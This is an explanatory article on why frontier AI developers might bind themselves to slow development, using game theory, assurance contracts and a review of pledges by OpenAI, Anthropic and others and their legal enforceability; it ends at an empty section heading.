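# Binding and conditional commitments between AI developers

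## Why a developer might want to bind itself

Binding and conditional commitments between AI developers are arrangements in which companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) limit their own conduct, on terms that leave a company worse off if it backs out. These companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2026 the debate is mostly about speed. Under a pacing agreement, developers would limit how fast they build or release more capable models. The strictest form is a coordinated pause, in which they all stop for a time.

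The argument for slowing down is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety research and regulation, and developers would do it jointly because one that slows alone mainly changes who leads. In 2023, an open letter asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, which Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes to each lab's lack of confidence that the others would follow. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a petition for an international pacing framework, and signatories cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab can slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

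### What counts as a commitment

A commitment is a step that makes a later choice difficult or impossible to reverse, so that others can rely on it. Many public statements are weaker than this. A company can revise a forecast of what it will do, or a statement of what it intends to do, without penalty. A promise gives others grounds for complaint if the company breaks it, but if breaking it carries no penalty, the company's incentives stay the same. Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it expects it would slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did so is a conditional forecast.

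The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He first thought of the idea as a graduate student and wrote it up in the 1950s, after five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. That work became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his later note on the idea's origin, quotes the sentence as the central claim.

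Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Declaring that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would. He could instead make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so a seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that the bet does nothing if the seller never learns of it, and that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

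Developers would be binding themselves for each other's benefit, unlike the house buyer, who binds himself against the seller. Schelling called this kind of commitment a "promise", using the word more strictly than in everyday speech to mean a commitment to the other party in a bargain. An agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Schelling pointed out that corporations have a "right" to be sued as well as a right to sue. Being open to lawsuits is useful because a company that was immune from them would struggle to borrow money.

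### Two games between two developers

How much binding two developers need depends on how much each would gain by breaking away. Suppose each must choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented payoffs to one developer, and higher is better.

| Game | Both slow | Both race | It races alone | It slows alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
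| Assurance game | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival slows, a developer gets 3 points by slowing and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing scores one point more in either case, so both race and get 1 each, though both would get 3 if they slowed. Better information about the rival does not change this. If the rival slows with probability p, slowing yields 3p on average and racing yields 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is one point better at every value of p, even when the rival is certain to slow.

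The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's that a commentary in Fortune (2026) applies to global AI competition. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If a developer thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to slow should race (2.5 against 2). If credible inspection raises that estimate to 80%, it should slow (3.2 against 2.8), without any payments or threats. Mutual racing is still a stable outcome, because a developer that expects its rival to race gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing.

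In the prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs. A penalty on racing alone does so once it is larger than 1, because it pulls the 4 below the 3 that both get for slowing together. The result is an assurance game, in which confidence matters again. With a penalty of size f, slowing is the better choice when p is above 1/f. A penalty of 1.5 therefore demands two-thirds confidence in the rival, and a penalty of 3 only one-third. (How large a sufficient penalty would be in money is a separate and harder matter.)

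Binding itself unconditionally doesn't help a developer either. If it commits to slowing no matter what, its rival in the prisoner's dilemma races and gets 4 as a free rider, benefiting from the developer's restraint without slowing down itself. A conditional commitment, which takes effect only if a stated condition is met, avoids this. Suppose one developer credibly binds itself to slow if its rival slows and to race if its rival races. The rival then gets 3 if it slows and 1 if it races, so it slows. This requires the first developer to be able to see what its rival has done. Schelling concluded that in games with this structure, once one side can bind itself to hold back, the other can safely move first, but if both must move at the same time, both need to be able to bind themselves.

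### The argument that AI companies face such a problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the argument to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which builds on an earlier model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. The paper begins with the forces that make companies in other industries pay for safety: customers, liability law and regulation. Each looks weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, or could exceed what a company can pay. Regulators need technical knowledge that is hard to acquire, and companies can relocate.

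Competition weakens these incentives further. If finishing first is worth more than finishing second, a company that shifts resources from safety to speed improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, the systems are so risky that winning is worth almost nothing even to the winner. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its interest to defect. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet safety in that industry hasn't declined in a similar way. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces maintain a minimum level of safety.

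Cooperation, as they define it, means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development while competing on everything else. A pacing agreement also restrains capability work itself, so the temptation to defect may well be larger than the one they described.

They name five factors that make cooperation likelier:

- high trust, or confidence that others will cooperate;
- shared upside, a large gain when everyone cooperates;
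- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone;
- low advantage, a small gain from exploiting others' cooperation;
- shared downside, a large loss when everyone defects.

All five factors follow from one inequality. Let a be a company's payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. Let p be its trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the other company cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d, so the other four factors determine how much trust a company needs. In the assurance game above, a one-point change in favor of cooperation in any single payoff lowers the required trust from two-thirds to one-half, whether mutual slowing rises from 4 to 5, slowing alone rises from 0 to 1, racing alone falls from 3 to 2, or mutual racing falls from 2 to 1.

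Askell and colleagues note that a first-mover advantage may not exist, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Without that advantage, developers have little reason to cut corners. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios and call it an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem. The employees' petition is some evidence that people inside the companies now feel the pressure, but it doesn't establish which of the two games the companies are in.

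### Why the choice of game is disputed

Several researchers disagree with the usual description of the labs' position, which Axios calls "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Most of their models are about countries, but the quantities they argue over have counterparts for firms.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that one model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. The first to arrive receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates arrives first with probability x, which is below one-half. Accelerating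 alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game in which mutual restraint is also stable. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is one-quarter, for instance, the threshold for c is 2.

The disagreement is largely over magnitudes that nobody has measured. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, emphasizes the probability of catastrophe. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt; if the two are equal in size, the chance must reach 50%. One commenter objected that the people in charge may see the prize as enormous, since they might expect superintelligent AI to save them from dying of old age. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks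 the outcomes in the same order as the assurance game above, with mutual restraint first and racing alone second. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that verification in such a game can be far from perfect, because it only has to raise confidence in the other side's restraint above a threshold short of certainty.

In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues instead that defection is the dominant strategy in AI development and that the barriers to coordination are higher than those nuclear arms control faced. But dominance is one of the five conditions Dasdan uses to identify such tragedies, so the diagnosis depends on whether the assumed payoffs are right.

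Two rivals may also have different preferences. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), presents a model in which, under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard prefers to race because it sees a chance to overtake. In the model, the temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. This is a problem for frontier developers, because several of them are close together.

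For companies there is a further reason to doubt the hopeful reading. A country that suffers a catastrophe bears much of the loss, but a company's financial loss is limited to what it can pay, as Askell and colleagues note. A firm that considered only its profits would therefore use a smaller value of c than society would. Askell and colleagues do not believe that firms consider only profits. Executives who fear for their own lives would use a much larger value.

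Cooperation is also easier when rivals meet repeatedly, because they can reward restraint and punish defection. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would turn the race back into something like a single round. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries during which computing power keeps doubling every six months. Both countries gain from restraint, but each is tempted to advance in secret, and a secret advance succeeds faster the longer the pause has lasted. The time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. With Gan's illustrative inputs, the pause can hold voluntarily for 18.9 months.

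A developer that cannot tell whether it is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma has reason to want both evidence about what its rivals are doing and a penalty for breaking the commitment. Evidence alone would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, and in an assurance game the penalty would place little burden on a developer that complies.

### Five questions to ask of a commitment

How strongly a commitment binds depends on its terms. Felstead reports Anthropic's view that, for a pause to be credible, its terms must specify what starts it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Schelling's analysis adds the action committed to and the consequences of breaking the commitment.

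1. What act does the developer promise? Others must be able to observe it. "Developing responsibly" is hard to check, while halting a specified kind of training run may be possible to check.
2. On what condition? The terms should name the rivals that must act too, or the event that obliges everyone to act.
3. Who judges whether the condition has been met and whether the developer has kept its word?
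4. What does a breach cost, compared with what the developer would gain by racing alone?
5. How can the developer withdraw? The house buyer's bet was only as firm as the third party's refusal to release him, and a developer that can release itself has committed to very little.

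## What AI developers have pledged, and how far it binds them

### Early pledges and the record of keeping them

OpenAI made the earliest pledge of this kind in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The company was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

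The Charter commits OpenAI to a drastic step. If OpenAI kept the commitment, the race between the two projects would end, because the one behind would join the one ahead. The condition is weak, however, because the Charter does not specify who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious or whose estimate of the rival's chances counts. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". A company that preferred to keep competing would only have to judge its rival insufficiently careful.

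OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. The clause survived the company's restructuring along with the rest of the Charter, according to *November update* by the advocacy group Not For Private Gain. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But in April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that leave out the idea of stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. A rival now has little basis for predicting whether OpenAI would honor the clause.

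In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Seven companies signed at first, and nine more signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was just over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

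A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study measured how much of the companies' compliance an outsider could confirm. A rival deciding whether to rely on a pledge has only the same public evidence.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever capabilities outpaced the safety procedures. People in the field call this an if-then commitment.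 If the developer's own model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards or stop.

Eight months later, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which take the same form. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. If it could not bring a model's risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

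Each signatory sets its own thresholds and assesses its own models against them, so two companies can both keep the Seoul promise while stopping at very different points. Summit promises were already open to some doubt. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

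An if-then commitment differs from a commitment that is conditional on what rivals do. Suppose developer A finds that its new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and developer B is a month behind. Under an if-then commitment, A stops until its safeguards are ready, whatever B does, while under a commitment conditional on rivals, A stops only if B does too.

A can check the if-then condition itself, because it concerns A's own model. But A may end up slowing alone while B free-rides. Making the pledge conditional on B slowing too avoids that, but A then needs information that B controls and may hide. It can also leave both waiting for the other to slow first, because if each has promised to slow if the other does, they keep their promises whether both slow or both race.

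### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In October 2024, Anthropic said in its notes on version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it was still maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

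Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the pledge before the pledge had ever required it to pause alone. For anyone deciding how much to rely on similar promises, when Anthropic withdrew the pledge matters as much as its reasons for doing so.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most at the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic would consider crossed if a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model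 to cause a catastrophe. A developer that could not make this argument would presumably have to stop. Anthropic's own plan, which it could carry out without slowing down, is to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish a risk report that at least one outside party has reviewed.

An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. In the policy, "highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

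| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
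| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These are firmer commitments than most that developers have published, because the text says "we will delay". But neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic cannot assess even one competitor's safety work, because the policy requires strong evidence about all of them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for delay are met and will have to use its best judgment.

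Anthropic also makes most of the judgments itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

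Anthropic can withdraw easily, because its board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company has promised only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. It has made smaller changes this way before. In 2024 it extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led it to put frequent tests ahead of better ones. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. Anthropic gave reasons each time, and some are persuasive, but a rival could not have prevented any of these changes or counted on advance warning. By July 8, 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4, which still lists the appendix on competitors.

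Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, and its new position does not fit well with them. It promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not bring below its threshold, with no exception for what competitors were doing.

### "We expect that we would"

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that could design their own successors. Favaro and Clark argue that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that this would require systems for verifying that developers everywhere had slowed. If such systems existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

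The condition in Anthropic's June statement suits the problem because it concerns what rivals do and requires proof of it. But the verb "expect" makes the statement only a forecast. If rivals verifiably slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic could truthfully say that it had expected to slow down and was wrong, and it would have broken no promise. By contrast, an observer can describe a breach of the appendix to the RSP, in which every competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic releases a highly capable model with weaker ones.

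An if-then commitment would bind Anthropic once its own model crossed a line, and a commitment conditional on rivals would bind it once they slowed. The June sentence doesn't bind Anthropic in either case. It also doesn't specify how much Anthropic would slow, for how long, which developers count as near the frontier, or who decides whether the verification is good enough. Favaro and Clark acknowledge some of these gaps in their list of the terms that a credible pause needs. The essay's firmer promise is that the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company, "will" research the verification systems that a pause would need.

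A forecast could still be useful if rivals could learn from it which game Anthropic thinks it is in. However, a developer that privately intended to race would have a reason to say the same thing. Even in the assurance game, a developer that races does better if its rival slows, so a developer gains from persuading its rival to slow whether or not it plans to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Rivals therefore learn little from a statement that a developer loses nothing by making, since honest and dishonest developers would both make it.

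### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry improve its models more slowly. He set out three steps: each company would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access; companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits; and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

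Only the step on evaluators carries a commitment, with the plan stating that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." This commitment does well on several of the five questions. The act is specific, it does not depend on rivals, and the evaluators would know if the company shut them out. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators may publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control, so they could also make any such exclusion public. The article objects that letting others check what Anthropic does is not the same as slowing down, and that every actual slowdown in the plan still depends on somebody else. That is correct, but a developer that wants rivals to trust a later promise to slow down would first need to give evaluators this kind of access.

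Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that he agreed with the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman's pledge matches the one step that Anthropic had already committed to on its own, and neither company made its pledge conditional on the other's.

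Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
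- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. On its face, this promise is unconditional, and because the six companies made it together, none bears the cost of auditing alone. The pledge doesn't limit the speed of development. It also sets no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums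 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. That makes its September promise the clearest case of a recent pledge turning into action. The public evidence for Altman's promise is mainly his post and OpenAI's signature on the Accord, which an occasional outside audit would satisfy. Amodei writes that the Accord "advocated" steps similar to his own, a weaker verb than "committed", which is used in the text he signed. He now wants legislation to cover risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Anthropic has taken some first steps toward following such rules voluntarily, and he writes that "we hope to formalize" them "over time".

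The November essay also weakens the June forecast. Amodei still wants the industry to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Favaro and Clark had written about a world with working verification, so the two texts do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a rival that had counted on Anthropic to join a verified pause would have reason to think that less likely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but no outsider can check what the company believes.

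### What the law can do about a broken pledge

None of these pledges specifies a penalty, so a company that breaks one risks only damage to its reputation or action under general law. In the United States, the most relevant provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 1983 policy statement that it considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that is likely to affect their choices.

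That test works best for statements of fact. If a developer told customers that outside experts had examined every model before release when they hadn't, the FTC would have a conventional case. The test is harder to apply to promises about the future. A promise is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, but a company that meant what it said and later changed its policy openly has not obviously misled anyone.

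The FTC has acted when a company applied a new policy to people who had relied on the old one. Gateway Learning had promised not to pass on its customers' personal information. It rented the information out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. In a 2004 settlement, it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. By analogy, the FTC could act against a developer that secretly ignored its pause pledge while customers chose it for its caution. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a developer that announced a change and applied it only from then on, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and the words "we expect" would weaken the case further.

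A rival developer could make little use of Section 5 in any case, because the provision is meant mainly to protect consumers and only the FTC can enforce it. A rival that had slowed down because of a promise might instead try promissory estoppel, under which courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on. But it would have trouble showing that its reliance was reasonable if the other developer had reserved the right to change its policy.

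The usual remedy is a settlement in which the company accepts an order to stop misrepresenting its conduct, often for 20 years. Snapchat accepted such an order in 2014 over its claim that messages disappeared. It paid no fine but accepted 20 years of outside monitoring of its privacy program. Companies generally face large penalties only when they break an earlier order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. Such an order against an AI developer would ordinarily stop it from claiming that it would pause, but would not require it to pause.

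California has come closer to enforcing the pledges themselves. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still relax many of its own rules if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from the RSP, so breaking the RSP would not automatically break the law.

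### The case for soft pledges

One good argument for soft pledges is that companies may copy a practice more readily when they know they can adjust it. Amodei writes in his November essay that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies then take more interest in the practice. The timing of later pledges is consistent with other companies following Anthropic. Anthropic published an if-then policy in September 2023, and 16 companies had accepted the same form by the following May. On September 12, 2026, it promised to admit outside evaluators, and by the end of the month six companies had signed up to outside assessment. Other pressures, including from governments, were at work in both cases, so the sequence does not prove that Anthropic's example was the cause.

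There are also reasons to keep commitments flexible. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. A promise that fixed those details now might tie a company to the wrong precautions. Arguably, a developer also shouldn't promise to stop if it would be right to break that promise because stopping alone would let a more reckless developer take the lead.

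On this view, Anthropic did not break its word in February. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that many people still took the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

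Critics reply that the impression was useful to the company. On the forum LessWrong, where *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also appeared, one commenter recalls that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company in this way. He writes that they said this when he questioned them about another promise he thought Anthropic had broken, and that they told him to hold the company to this one. If his account is accurate, Anthropic gained some of the trust that a binding commitment earns while remaining free to withdraw.

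The damage may extend to other developers' promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says some observers concluded from the episode that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. He describes the reaction as "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Leading by example has also spread only practices that don't make a company fall behind its rivals: publishing frameworks, running tests and admitting auditors. It can even speed up AI development. Amodei acknowledges that leading by example works best for the company in front and that being in front accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby encourages its rivals to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety practices.

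The defense of soft pledges is a convincing argument against promising to stop alone, but a much weaker one for letting Anthropic keep judging its own conditional promises. The company could let an outside body decide whether its competitors have strong safeguards, and it could require six months' notice before any weakening of its policy takes effect. With conditions like those in its appendix, neither change would force it to wait while a careless rival overtook it.

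## Contracts that bind only if enough others sign

An assurance contract binds its signers only once enough parties have signed, and otherwise releases or refunds them. Developers that sign one do not have to wait for each other to slow down first, because all signers become bound at the same time.

Economists developed the theory of these contracts for public goods, such as flood defenses, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. A slowdown in AI development has the same property. But almost all the models and experiments involve money, which is easier to promise, collect and return than restraint.

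### How an assurance contract works

An organizer offers to carry out a project at a stated price per person and sets a deadline and a threshold, which is the number of signatures or the amount of money the project needs. If the project reaches the threshold in time, every signer owes the agreed share and the organizer carries out the project. If not, the contract lapses and the organizer refunds any money already collected. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) puts federal deposit insurance and Groupon's daily deals in the same family, because in each case people get their money back under conditions that depend on others' actions. Unlike sanctions, which penalize refusal, such guarantees make cooperation less risky.

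*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Alexander Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A lower dike is useless. The table shows one resident's payoff under three rules.

| Rule | He helps, others help | He stays home, others help | He helps, others stay home | Nobody helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 900 | 950 | −100 | 0 |
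| Work starts only if enough people come | 900 | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a contract, the resident does better by staying home whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Tabarrok points out that the resident has two reasons to stay home. If the others stay home, he doesn't want to waste his effort on a dike that won't hold. If the others build it, he would like the protection without the work. The reasons are separate because even residents who would never knowingly free-ride would stay home if each thought the others weren't coming.

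The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by announcing that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. A resident who comes when too few others do then loses nothing, instead of 100. Residents are still tempted to let others do the work, since staying home gives them 950 and working gives them 900. If work instead starts only when everyone comes, a resident who stays home gets no dike, so that temptation disappears too.

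Even then, the dike may not be built, because a resident who expects some neighbor to stay home thinks his own choice makes no difference. With 25 residents, more than 33 million combinations of choices are stable, meaning that no resident could do better by changing only his own choice, and just one of them produces a dike. If the walk to the town hall takes even a little effort, the only stable outcomes are that everyone comes or that nobody does. Residents who expect a poor turnout then have a reason to stay home, so the expectation is self-fulfilling.

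In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, each gets 3 if both slow and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose they are offered a contract to slow that takes effect only if both sign, and that an outside body can enforce it. Each developer then gets 3 if both sign and 1 otherwise, because without the contract both race. Signing can't leave a developer worse off, but it gains nothing by signing if its rival refuses. Any small drawback to signing, such as a bad reaction from investors, would therefore tip a developer that expects a refusal toward refusing too.

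### Paying signers when the contract fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which also pays signers a bonus if too few people sign. If fewer than K people sign, the organizer pays each signer a bonus of F. If K or more sign, each signer pays S, and the organizer provides a good worth V to every person, whether or not they signed.

Suppose ten people each value a project at 15, and the project costs 80. The organizer asks each of them to pay 10 if all ten sign. If fewer sign, the organizer refunds each signer and adds a bonus of 1. If the other nine sign, signing gives the tenth person 15 − 10 = 5, while refusing stops the project and gives her 0. If any of the others refuses, signing gives her the bonus of 1 and refusing gives her 0. Signing is better for her whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy.

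All ten therefore sign, and the organizer collects 100 and pays no bonuses. It risked at most 9, because no more than nine people can sign without completing the contract. In theory the bonus can be very small. Tabarrok compares the bonus to deposit insurance, where a promise to repay depositors after a bank run removes the reason for a run, so the insurer never has to pay. But people must believe the promise, and he assumes that a court would enforce the bonus as it would enforce a lottery's promise to pay its winners.

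The argument depends on every signature being necessary. Suppose eight are enough and nothing else changes.

| Number of others who sign | Her payoff if she signs | Her payoff if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 5 | 15 |

If eight or nine others sign, the project goes ahead without a further signer and she benefits for free, so signing is no longer her dominant strategy. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok describes a donor who pays $80 for a good worth $100 to her, and calls donating "a win-win". Donating is a win-win only when the project needs that particular donor.

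Tabarrok shows that when the threshold K is below the full group, every stable outcome in which each person makes a definite choice has exactly K signers. In the example, eight of the ten people sign and two ride free, so the project goes ahead. But there are 45 possible pairs of free riders, and everyone would like to be in the pair. If people cannot agree on who stays out, and each signs with the same probability, the only stable probability is about 69%. The project then goes ahead only about 37% of the time, compared with about 22% without the bonus. Tabarrok sets such outcomes aside because an organizer seeking the largest profit would require all ten signatures.

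Signing would also be a dominant strategy at any threshold if the organizer could keep non-signers from using the project, as the owner of a bridge can. The organizer of a slowdown can't do this, because the main benefit, lower risk, also reaches companies that refuse to sign.

### Holdouts and hidden preferences

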